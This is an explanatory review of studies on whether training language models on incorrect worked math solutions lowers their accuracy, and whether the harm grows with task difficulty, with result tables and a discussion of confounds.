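# Whether wrong solutions in fine-tuning data lower a language model's accuracy, and how the harm depends on task difficulty

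## Fine-tuning on worked solutions, and what counts as a wrong one

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on chosen examples, which makes it more likely to produce text like them. For mathematics, the examples are usually problems with worked solutions. People write these solutions slowly, so developers mostly have a model write them. The model that writes the solutions is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model can be both.

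The teacher models that write solutions for fine-tuning make mistakes. The usual remedy is to compare each solution's final answer with a known reference answer and discard the solutions that don't match. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, skipped the check and found that their student model lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but not on two easier sets. They guessed that those two sets were too easy to show the harm. Later experiments differ on how large the harm is, and in some, the check itself did harm. The results differ partly because researchers use the same names for different measurements.

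### What the student learns from a solution

A solution, or reasoning path, consists of steps followed by a final answer. The steps can be sentences, a program, or a mixture. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard training objective. For a problem x and a solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, the student's loss is

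loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the solution, given the problem and the solution so far. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average of this sum over all the solutions in the set. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3. No term in the formula depends on whether the solution is right.

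One of the GSM8K problems that Chen and colleagues reprint shows what this means in practice. A dance class has 20 students. 20% enrol in contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students enrol in jazz, and the rest enrol in hip-hop. What percentage of the class enrols in hip-hop? The reference answer is 60. Suppose a teacher writes four solutions:

| Steps | Final answer | Answer filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
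| 20% of 20 is 4; 16 remain; 25% of 16 is 4; 12 remain; 12/20 = 60% | 60 | keeps it |
| 20% of 20 is 4; 25% of 20 is 5; 20 − 4 − 5 = 11; 11/20 = 55% | 55 | discards it |
| 20% of 20 is 4; 16 remain; 25% of 16 is 4; 12 remain; 12/20 = 65% | 65 | discards it |
| 20% of 20 is 4; 25% of 20 is 5; 20 − 4 − 5 = 12; 12/20 = 60% | 60 | keeps it |

The answer filter, shown in the last column, keeps a solution only if its final answer matches the reference, so the student trains on the two solutions that end in 60. Without the filter, it would train on all four. The solution that ends in 55 would teach the student to take 25% of the whole class, but the loss would also reward it for copying that solution's correct first step and sensible plan.

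### The filter checks the answer, not the steps

Two of the four verdicts in the table are questionable. The solution that ends in 65 is correct until its last division. The solution in the final row contains a misreading of the question and then a subtraction error, which cancel each other out.

Real fine-tuning data include wrong solutions whose reasoning is mostly right. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives two solutions to the product 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004. Both rewrite each factor as (k+1)/k and cancel nearly everything. The correct solution runs k from 1 to 501 and gets 502, while the other runs k from 2 to 502 and gets 503/2. A filter that checks the final answer rejects the second solution, although a teacher would give it most of the credit.

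Conversely, faulty reasoning can reach the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) quotes a multiple-choice question about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and concluded that the answer was therefore "train station", which matched the reference answer. It had seen hints containing the answer during training and had apparently learned to rely on them. The filter is weakest on multiple-choice questions, since a guess among five options is right about 20% of the time. Reaching a correct number by chance is much less likely, and in the same study's addition tasks a faulty calculation nearly always produced a wrong sum.

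A solution can be wrong in its steps, its answer, or both. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) grades the steps and the answer separately. Its training sets include solutions that are wrong throughout, solutions with bad steps and a correct answer pasted on the end, and solutions with good steps and an incorrect answer pasted on. A filter that checks only the answer would keep the second kind and discard the third. Most other experiments use such a filter and count any solution it rejects as wrong, whether the solution has a slip in the last line or is complete nonsense.

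### Where the filter came from

Zelikman and colleagues designed STaR, the usual starting point, to let a model learn from its own reasoning so that nobody would have to write thousands of examples. They showed GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it reason its way to an answer for every training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. They explicitly assumed that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is of better quality than reasoning that does not. In a fuller version, the model retried the questions it had failed with the answer as a hint, because it could learn nothing from a question without a correct solution. On GSM8K, the version without hints trained on only a quarter of the training data but still reached 10.1% on the test, against 5.8%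 for GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, simplified the loop to a single round, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the solutions that come with GSM8K, then sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem. They removed solutions with wrong answers or with calculations that failed when Python redid them, which is a stricter filter than checking the answer alone. Then they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. For LLaMA-7B, this left about five of the 53 correct solutions per problem. Adding these to the training data raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. Because the baseline was trained on the original solutions alone, the comparison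 shows that extra correct solutions help but doesn't measure the effect of including the rejected ones.

By 2025, developers routinely filtered out wrong solutions before fine-tuning. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed the same overall recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes accuracy checks for mathematics, code and precise instruction following. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) points out that the method requires existing reference answers.

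Some developers now grade a solution's steps as well as its answer. *ZGCM-1* (2026) requires coherent and complete reasoning in addition to a reliable answer, and its filters kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate examples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses a language model to reject reasoning that is incoherent or takes shortcuts. The survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues provides some evidence for this approach, citing work in which selecting solutions by the relevance and coherence of their steps gave better results than filtering by answer alone.

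OpenThoughts, a series of open training sets for reasoning models, used verified solutions in its early releases but dropped verification in OpenThoughts3. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports later training on an unverified version of an early set. The results suggested that verification may have hurt a student model with 7 billion parameters and helped one with 32 billion.

### Three training sets and one number

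Experiments on this question use up to three kinds of training set. Correct-only sets contain the solutions that pass the answer filter, wrong-only sets contain those that fail it, and unfiltered sets contain all of the teacher model's solutions. Nobody would normally train on a wrong-only set, but it provides the cleanest test of whether correctness matters.

The penalty is the student's accuracy after correct-only training minus its accuracy after unfiltered or wrong-only training, in percentage points. If a student scores 70% after correct-only training and 68% after unfiltered training, the penalty is 2 points. A negative penalty means the student did better with the wrong solutions. The penalty cannot exceed the correct-only score, so a student that scores 4% on a very hard test after correct-only training can lose at most 4 points.

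How to interpret a loss of accuracy from wrong solutions depends on the sizes of the correct-only and unfiltered sets. Chen and colleagues compared the two with and without a limit of nine solutions per problem. With the limit, the correct-only set had 44,771 solutions and the unfiltered set 46,740, so wrong solutions mostly took places that correct ones would otherwise have filled. Without it, the sets had 89,530 and 126,391 solutions. The unfiltered set was then larger by about 37,000 solutions, and filtering shrank the data by 29%.

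Comparing training sets of equal size shows whether a wrong solution helps the student as much as a right one. When filtering shrinks the set, the comparison shows instead whether a developer who has already paid for the solutions should discard the wrong ones. The results can differ because a wrong solution may help less than a right one but more than no solution. The penalty is then positive at equal size and negative when the wrong solutions are extras. With a fixed number of passes over the data, the larger set also gives the student more updates, which complicates the second comparison.

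How much the filter removes depends on how good the teacher is at the problems. In *LightReasoner* (2025), each model wrote one solution to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and the filter kept between 4,000 and 7,000 solutions, depending on the model. When a strong teacher solves easy problems, the filter removes so few solutions that whether to use it hardly matters.

Training sets of similar size can still differ in the difficulty of their problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a teacher to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained one student on the 22,222 correct solutions and another on the 25,778 wrong ones. A problem the teacher always solves appears 16 times in the correct-only set and never in the wrong-only set, and the reverse holds for a problem it never solves. The student trained on wrong solutions therefore gets harder problems as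 well as worse solutions. In another experiment, they kept the correct solutions fixed and added up to five wrong ones for each, which avoids replacing easier problems with harder ones but makes the training set larger.

### Difficult for whom?

Difficulty here means how often a model fails, which can be measured in at least two places, on the test and on the training problems. The two can vary independently. In their experiment without the filter, Chen and colleagues trained student models on GSM8K problems and tested them on GSM8K and on easier problems, so only the difficulty of the test varied. A developer can't learn from such a result whether wrong solutions to hard training problems do more damage than wrong solutions to easy ones.

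Both kinds of difficulty also depend on the student model. Yu, Liang and colleagues counted a problem as already solvable if the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. From the same pool, DAPO-Math-17K, they collected 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for the larger Qwen3-14B-Base.

How hard a test is for a student model also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Code LLaMA 7B on GSM8K solutions only, it got 10.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they added solutions to MATH training problems, it got 43.2%. MATH was hard for the first student largely because it looked unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

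### The tests, from easy to hard

Chen and colleagues roughly rank the older benchmarks by difficulty, with SVAMP and ASDiv about equally easy, GSM8K harder, and MATH much harder.

ASDiv covers the types of problem taught in elementary school, and Chen and colleagues used 2,215 of its problems. A typical one asks how many goal kicks a boy has left if he plans 98, takes 43 and then takes 36 more. SVAMP has 1,000 problems, made by altering the structure of some ASDiv problems, often so that the text contains a number that the solver should ignore or combine differently. Most SVAMP problems need one or two operations. GSM8K problems need two to eight, and the dataset has 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. They call for algebra and other school mathematics at competition level, such as counting the vertical asymptotes of 2/(x² +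 x − 6).

Scores mostly agree with this order. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B got 90.1% on ASDiv, 85.3% on SVAMP and 48.6% on MATH. The order is less reliable among the easier tests. Chen and colleagues list scores of 38.0% on SVAMP and 13.3% on GSM8K for LLaMA-2 7B before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version got 31.9% on SVAMP and 41.3% on GSM8K, so SVAMP was the harder of the two for that model.

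Above MATH come the competitions themselves. AMC and AIME are successive rounds of the American high-school contests, and OlympiadBench collects problems at olympiad level. Yu, Liang and colleagues tested four students on all of these, averaging over 16 attempts at each problem. After correct-only training with the standard loss, the students scored as follows (in %):

| Student | MATH | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
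| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 56.8 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 76.4 | 51.4 | 39.2 | 12.3 |

The order is the same for every student. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points and small differences in AIME scores mean little.

HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, is also at the hard end. The student models in the table can solve very little of AIME 2024, whereas a far stronger system in *Believe Your Model* (2026), which votes over many attempts, got 90.0% on it. That system got 82.6% on AIME 2025 and 73.8% on HMMT 2025.

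Two other tests, Countdown and MBPP, don't fit naturally into this order. In Countdown, the student has to combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Many expressions can be correct, so the filter evaluates the expression instead of comparing it with a reference. MBPP consists of short Python programming tasks, and the filter runs each program on test cases. A score of 50% on either test isn't comparable to 50% on MATH, because the tasks are of a different kind.

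## The view that wrong solutions cost accuracy, and cost more on harder tests

The case for the answer filter rests on the claims that a student loses accuracy when wrong solutions stay in its training data, and that it loses more on harder tests, so a developer who looks only at an easy test may miss the damage. Both effects appear in a short experiment that Chen and colleagues published in March 2024, in a paper mostly about how many different solutions to each problem are worth having.

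### Four hundred programs per question

The teachers were four ToRA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. A ToRA model solves a problem by writing a short Python program, with some explanation, and reporting what the program prints. Chen and colleagues had each model write 100 solutions to every GSM8K training question, sampling with enough randomness to make the solutions vary. That gave 400 solutions per question, nearly three million in all.

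Many of these were copies. One question asks what Tina earns if she makes $18 an hour, gets time and a half after eight hours a day, and works ten hours a day for five days. If two programs each compute her regular pay, then her overtime pay, and then add the two, they are the same solution even if their variables have different names. To remove copies, Chen and colleagues parsed each program into a tree of operations, replaced the names of variables and functions with standard letters, and kept one program from each group of identical trees. This method misses some copies, and it left 43 programs for the question about Tina when a manual check found only ten ways to solve it.

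They then built training sets with and without the answer filter, which kept only programs that ran and gave the right answer. One pair of sets had at most nine randomly chosen programs per question, and the other had all the distinct programs. They trained the student, Code LLaMA 7B, for one epoch on each set. The scores below are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of SVAMP and ASDiv.

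| Programs per question | Training set | Solutions | GSM8K | SVAMP and ASDiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 9 | Correct-only | 44,771 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Up to 9 | Unfiltered | 46,740 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| All | Correct-only | 89,530 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| All | Unfiltered | 126,391 | 71.7 | 73.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty was 1.6 points with the limit of nine and 2.5 points without it. On the two easier sets, it was −0.1 and 0.3 points, effectively zero. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lower difficulty of those sets in a single sentence and don't test the explanation further. They call their ranking of the benchmarks a rough estimate and support it by describing the kinds of problems in each set, not how often models fail on them.

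The comparison without a limit is more informative because the unfiltered student had every correct solution that the correct-only student had, plus about 37,000 wrong ones. It also got more training, about 990 parameter updates against 700, but still did worse on GSM8K. Its 71.7% is roughly what the correct-only student reached with a third as many solutions. If the result holds up, adding the wrong solutions lowered that student's accuracy.

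### How 2% wrong became 29% wrong

The teachers were very good at GSM8K, even though 29% of the solutions in the training set are wrong. On average, 392 of the 400 programs for a question passed the filter, so only about 2% of the raw samples gave a wrong answer or failed to run.

Deduplication removed about 97% of the correct programs but less than half of the wrong ones. The teachers wrote about 2.9 million correct programs, of which 89,530 were distinct, and only some 60,000 wrong programs, of which about 37,000 remained. There are a few standard ways to get a GSM8K question right and many ways to get it wrong, so wrong programs are rarely exact copies of each other.

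This limits what a developer can learn from the experiment. A developer who samples solutions from a strong teacher and trains on all of them, including duplicates, will have a training set with perhaps 2% wrong solutions, and the table doesn't show whether so few do any harm. The 2% figure probably depends on the teachers having trained on the same questions. ToRA-Code 7B gets 72.6% on GSM8K's test questions, far below the 98% that the four models together reached on the training questions.

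All 37,000 wrong programs belong to at most half of the questions, because all 400 programs for each of the other questions were correct. The unfiltered set therefore also leans towards the questions that the teachers got wrong more often.

### How firm the penalties are

When two students each answer about 73% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error from testing on these questions rather than others like them.) The penalties of 1.6 and 2.5 points are therefore about 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors from zero, so neither is convincing on its own.

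That calculation assumes the students took different tests, but they answered the same questions. Two students of the same kind will mostly fail on the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If one student was right and the other wrong on, say, 15% of the questions, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points, and the larger penalty would be a bit over two standard errors. Calculating the actual standard error would require both students' results on each question.

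The claim about difficulty requires the penalty to be larger on GSM8K than on the easier sets. The difference is 1.7 points with the limit of nine and 2.2 points without it, and its standard error, calculated in the same unpaired way, is about 2.1 points. Both differences are therefore only about one standard error, and they are not independent because the data overlap.

Training also adds noise. Apart from one check on deduplication, Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, so each score in the table appears to come from one run. They report three different GSM8K scores for a student trained on up to nine correct programs per GSM8K question: 71.4% in this comparison, 72.6% where they discuss adding MATH solutions, and 73.8% where they test robustness to changed numbers. One likely reason for the differences is that the nine programs were randomly chosen again. The 2.4-point spread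 is larger than the 1.6-point penalty. The penalty could also be an underestimate, since comparing 73.8% with 69.8% would make it 4 points.

### Difficulty is not the only thing that differs

Even if the contrast is real, the easier sets differ from GSM8K in more than difficulty. Most obviously, the student was trained on GSM8K questions. A wrong solution teaches it to misread or miscalculate questions of that style, so the harm would probably show up mainly on those questions. SVAMP and ASDiv come from elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues describe them as similar to the training data but not part of the same domain.

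A test that is harder than GSM8K and comes from a different source could separate the two explanations. The drop in accuracy should be larger on that test than on GSM8K if difficulty matters, and smaller if origin matters. MATH would be the natural choice, but the comparison covers only GSM8K and the easier sets. Including MATH might not have settled much, because a student trained on GSM8K alone solves so few MATH problems that its accuracy could not fall much.

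The supposedly easier sets, SVAMP and ASDiv, were also just as hard for the student as GSM8K, measured by how often it failed. After training on all the correct programs, it got 74.2% on GSM8K and averaged 73.3% on SVAMP and ASDiv. It had not reached a ceiling on those two sets, since also training it on solutions to MATH problems raised the average to 76.5%.

The easier sets do differ in that their scores were saturated, which is distinct from the sets being easy. GSM8K solutions of any kind hardly moved those scores. Chen and colleagues note that student models did well on these sets with a single correct program per question. Going from five programs per question to 27 raised the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 74.1%, but the average on the easier sets only from 72.9% to 73.4%. If tens of thousands of extra correct solutions barely change a score, it would be odd for wrong ones to change it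 much.

### The same comparison on four tasks

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Shape of Thought* by training a separate student for each task and testing it on that task, which removes the mismatch between training and test problems. They also compared correct-only data with wrong-only data, a sharper contrast than using a set that is 29% wrong.

Gemma-2-27B-IT, the teacher for all four tasks, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. The researchers sorted these by whether the final answer was correct and, where both kinds existed, picked one of each at random. The students were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and each trained for ten passes over its training set. The table gives each student's highest test accuracy during training. The correct-only result comes first, then the wrong-only result, with the penalty in brackets. MATH500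 consists of 500 problems from the MATH test.

| Task | Solutions per set | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 594 | 38 / 40 (−2) | 58 / 59 (−1) | 70 / 69 (1) |
| MATH500 | 5,809 correct, 6,076 wrong | 23 / 19 (4) | 22 / 23 (−1) | 52 / 53 (−1) |
| MBPP | 354 | 29 / 26 (3) | 49 / 43 (6) | 47 / 45 (2) |
| Countdown | 7,131 | 36 / 16 (20) | 38 / 21 (17) | 34 / 18 (16) |

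The results for Gemma-2-2B fit this view. The model scored slightly higher on GSM8K after fine-tuning on only wrong solutions than after fine-tuning on only correct ones, but 4 points lower on MATH500 and 20 points lower on Countdown. Before fine-tuning, when shown four worked examples, it solved 25% of GSM8K, 17% of MATH500 and 6% of Countdown, so the loss in accuracy grew as the starting score fell.

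The Countdown result is far too large to be chance. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and all three students show the same effect. The MATH500 result for Gemma-2-2B is better established than any result in the 2024 experiment, because Chandra and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. Correct-only training gave 22.3% on average and wrong-only training 18.3%, and neither varied by more than about a point between runs. The size of this penalty depends on the training settings. Across six combinations of batch size and learning rate, it ranged from 0 to 4 points, and the main experiment used the combination with the largest penalty.

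Llama-3.1-8B, however, shows no penalty on MATH500. This may be partly because the scores reported are the best ones. Averaged over all of training, its accuracy was 18% with correct solutions and 15% with wrong ones, a penalty of 3 points, the same as Gemma's by that measure. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of MATH500 before fine-tuning, and neither set of solutions improved on that. When the three students trained on their own solutions to MATH problems, the penalties were 4 points for Gemma, 3 for Llama and 1 for Qwen. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, had a penalty of 2 points with the 27-billion-parameter teacher. So the penalty for wrong-only data on MATH500 was usually a few points, and sometimes zero.

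### Whether the four tasks really test difficulty

The tasks differ in the amount of training as well as in difficulty. The teacher was so good at GSM8K that the researchers collected only 594 wrong solutions, and they cut the correct-only set to match. At Gemma's batch size of 64, ten passes over 594 solutions make about 93 updates, compared with more than 1,100 for Countdown, so wrong solutions had much less opportunity to lower accuracy on GSM8K. Without a comparison that uses the same number of solutions for every task, one can't say how much of the contrast between −2 and 20 comes from the tests.

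All three student models lost accuracy on MBPP after training on only 354 wrong solutions, which is some evidence that even a small set of wrong solutions can lower accuracy. But the test has 200 problems and the standard error is close to 5 points, so each result is weak evidence by itself.

The correct and wrong GSM8K sets also contain different problems. The wrong solutions come from questions that the teacher sometimes failed, while the researchers drew the 594 correct solutions at random from 6,913, most of them presumably for easier questions. The harder questions may have helped the students trained on wrong solutions enough to make up for the errors. On Countdown, where wrong solutions were plentiful, Chandra and colleagues did not need to shrink either set.

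Countdown is also a different kind of task. One problem asks for 57 from the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct solution finds (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A wrong one tries a few combinations and settles on 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. The whole task is to find the right combination, and the wrong solution demonstrates giving up before finding it. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea splits 24 kilos of sugar into four bags and half of one bag spills. A wrong solution correctly works out 6 kilos per bag, 3 lost and 3 left in the torn bag, but then miscounts the three full bags. A student can still learn most of what it needs from that solution. The large loss of accuracy on Countdown may therefore reflect how little a student can learn from a failed search, whether or not the problems are difficult.

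The ranking by difficulty also changes after training. After correct-only training, Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of Countdown and 23% of MATH500, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 38% and 22%. MATH500 was therefore the harder test for these trained students, but it had the smaller penalty. The students had more room to improve on Countdown. Relative to Gemma's score with four worked examples, correct solutions added 30 points on Countdown and wrong ones added 10, while on MATH500 they added 6 and 2, so wrong solutions gave a third of the benefit on both tests. This ratio doesn't hold for Llama, and it changes if gains are measured from the score without examples, but it suggests that the penalty rises partly because the student has more to learn.

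Chandra and colleagues stress that training on a model's wrong solutions often works better than training on correct solutions written by people. After a test with paraphrased solutions, they attribute this partly to style. They don't present their work as a defence of the answer filter, but their tables include figures that support it. The Countdown result is the clearest sign that correctness can matter a great deal.

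### Other studies in which removing wrong solutions helped

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, a benchmark of ways to prepare training data. They had Gemini-1.5-Pro write solutions for seven text tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, with and without the answer filter. ARC, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA are question-answering sets, Date Understanding asks about calendar dates, and ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another. Each score is the mean of three runs.

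| Task | Unfiltered | Correct-only | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 55.63 | 62.86 | 7.23 |
| GSM8K | 24.30 | 30.27 | 5.97 |
| StrategyQA | 58.08 | 61.43 | 3.35 |
| Date Understanding | 57.02 | 58.69 | 1.67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.37 | 70.72 | 1.35 |
| MATH | 4.38 | 5.04 | 0.66 |
| ANLI | 23.92 | 24.11 | 0.19 |

The filter raised accuracy on all seven tests, by 2.9 points on average. (The paper reports a gain of 1.93 points, because its "no selection" baseline repeats the scores of a student trained without any reasoning.) The gain on every test is good evidence that wrong solutions lower accuracy. The results don't support the claim that the harm is greater on harder tests, since the two tests with the lowest scores, MATH and ANLI, gained the least from the filter. That may be a floor effect. The student solved 9.32% of MATH before fine-tuning and about half as much afterwards,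 with or without the filter.

Another result in the same benchmark makes the gains hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues trained the student on a quarter of the unfiltered data, it scored 42.99% on GSM8K, compared with 24.30% when they used all the data. On ARC, it scored about 80% with a quarter of the data and about 55% with all of it. For some reason, this student did worse when it trained on more of the teacher's solutions. The answer filter also makes the training set smaller, so some of its benefit might have come from removing solutions, whether right or wrong. Comparing the filtered set with a random sample of the same size would have separated the two effects.

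Outside the text tasks, the filter's effects were larger and less consistent. Students trained on filtered solutions scored 13.6 points higher on CLEVR, a test of reasoning about images, but 8.1 points lower on WebArena, where a model carries out tasks on websites. A stricter filter, in which a language model judged each solution for coherence, correctness and clarity, did not help on the text tasks. The student averaged 41.0% with this filter, slightly below the 41.8% without filtering.

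Two smaller results weakly support this view. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) describes a training method with three components, one of them a quality filter. When the researchers removed each component in turn on ARC, ANLI and Date Understanding, the filter appeared to contribute the most consistently. But it removes solutions with faulty steps as well as those with wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how much removing wrong answers helps on its own. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teacher models attempted each question several times, and student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters trained on one correct solution per question. The average gain was about 1 point with 8 attempts, and results were marginally worse with 32 or 64.

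The largest harm comes from errors that researchers add on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* starts with 6,913 correct GSM8K solutions and corrupts increasing shares of them, from 10% to 100%. In each corrupted solution, a script changes one calculation and carries the mistake through to the end. OLMo-2-1B scored 43.61% after training on the intact solutions and an average of 13.80% after training on sets in which every solution was corrupt. A question counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

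The 30-point loss on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that easier tests hide the harm, because GSM8K isn't easy for a model with one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-2-1B solved only 22% of the questions in a single attempt. The intact and corrupt solutions belong to the same questions and the sets are equal in size, so neither the mix of problems nor the amount of training can explain the loss. The design's weakness is that no teacher wrote these solutions. The researchers modelled the errors on mistakes they had found in a model's output, but a set in which every solution has an error of one chosen type is more systematically wrong than anything a developer would collect by sampling.

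### Two results that don't fit

The 2024 experiment found a penalty on GSM8K, but *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found the opposite on the same test. It covers 15 teachers at four sampling temperatures, with LLaMA-1B as the student. Each teacher wrote 16 solutions per question. For the filtered version, the researchers dropped the wrong solutions and repeated correct ones until there were 16 again. Students trained on the unfiltered sets did better. Both sets had the same number of solutions, so size can't explain the difference, but the filtered sets contained more repeats. Repeats seem to add little, since sets of distinct programs in the 2024 experiment beat sets of equal size with copies left in. The result may therefore mean only that a new solution, right or wrong, helped that student more than a second copy of one it already had.

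The other result concerns the difficulty of the training problems. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, split mathematics problems with solutions already labelled as correct or incorrect into easy and hard groups, then trained student models on correct-only or mixed solutions from each group. On AIME 2024, the students trained on easy problems scored 45.00% with correct-only data and 40.22% with mixed data, a penalty of 4.8 points. Those trained on hard problems scored 45.63% with correct-only data and 47.29% with mixed data, a gain of 1.7 points. The individual AIME figures are shaky, but the differences went in the same directions on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where they were about a point or less.

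Su and colleagues used the same tests throughout, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the idea that wrong solutions do more harm on harder tests. The results do show how easily a developer could misapply that idea. Someone who concluded from the 2024 experiment that filtering matters most for hard problems might filter only the hard training problems, which is the reverse of what worked for Su and colleagues.

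## The view that wrong solutions teach nearly as well as right ones

Some researchers think the answer filter selects for the wrong property. They believe the student already has most of the mathematics it needs, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to split a problem into parts, write out each step and carry on until it has an answer. They think a solution with a mistake can demonstrate this about as well as one without. *Hint Tuning* (2026) says wrong solutions teach a model "how to reason rather than what to answer".

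Yu, Liang and colleagues call this the Behavioral Hypothesis and have tested it in the most detail. In their example, the problem is to compute 8/4 · 12/8 · … · 2008/2004. The wrong solution writes the factors as (k+1)/k but starts at k = 2 instead of k = 1, so it multiplies 3/2 · 4/3 · … · 503/502 instead of 2/1 · 3/2 · … · 502/501. Each numerator still cancels the next denominator, but the result is 503/2 instead of 502.

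A student model trained on the wrong solution still practises spotting the pattern, writing out the factors and cancelling them. The mistake is in the range of k, and every later step follows correctly from it.

### A gap of about one point

Yu and colleagues trained four student models on either the 22,222 correct or the 25,778 wrong solutions that Qwen3-4B had written to 3,000 problems. They trained once with the standard loss and once with an alternative that replaces −log p with −p for each token, which puts much less weight on tokens the student finds unlikely. The table gives average accuracy (in %) over MATH, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. Each cell has the correct-only result, then the wrong-only result, with the penalty in brackets.

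| Student | Before training | Standard loss | Alternative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 / 25.9 (0.6) | 30.7 / 30.5 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 / 43.2 (−0.4) | 44.1 / 42.7 (1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 / 38.0 (1.2) | 39.6 / 38.7 (0.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 / 26.7 (2.5) | 29.6 / 29.0 (0.6) |

By their calculation, students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the gain from fine-tuning. The second figure is more informative, because a student that learned nothing would still have its original accuracy. Training on wrong solutions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and accuracy was lower in seven of the eight comparisons, so wrong solutions probably did slightly worse. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the standard loss, which lost 2.5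 points and kept only 79% of the gain.

The gap was about as small on tests of general knowledge, science and programming, and it went in both directions.

The wrong-only set was 16% larger and leaned towards harder problems, and either difference could have offset some of the harm from the mistakes. Two other experiments in the paper suggest that the choice of problems had little effect. In one, students did about equally well when trained on many correct solutions to each of 500 problems or a few to each of 16,000. The other used only easy problems.

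### What the students seem to have learned

In the experiment with easy problems, Yu and colleagues used the 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base could already solve and the 643 that Qwen3-14B-Base could. They sampled about as many solutions as in the main experiment and trained the two students on them. Accuracy rose nearly as much as it did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

The students could already find the answers to those problems, so they can't have gained much from learning them. That supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches a way of working. The experiment shows that students can improve without new facts, but it doesn't show that false ones are harmless, because the solutions were correct. Harder problems also seem to have given students little extra benefit, which makes it less likely that they hid much harm from wrong solutions in the main comparison.

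Another test checked whether student models had memorised the mistakes. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those problems, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If it had simply memorised the wrong answers, its score would have fallen. Memorising them may have been difficult anyway, because 16 attempts at a hard problem can produce many different wrong answers.

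Training Qwen3-4B-Base on correct solutions to science questions raised its average on the five mathematics tests from 19.1% to 44.6%, and training it on wrong ones raised the average to 43.7%. Correct mathematics solutions raised it to only 42.8%. If science solutions prepare a model for mathematics tests as well as mathematics solutions do, the model can't be relying much on the facts in the science solutions. That would help explain why wrong ones worked nearly as well as correct ones.

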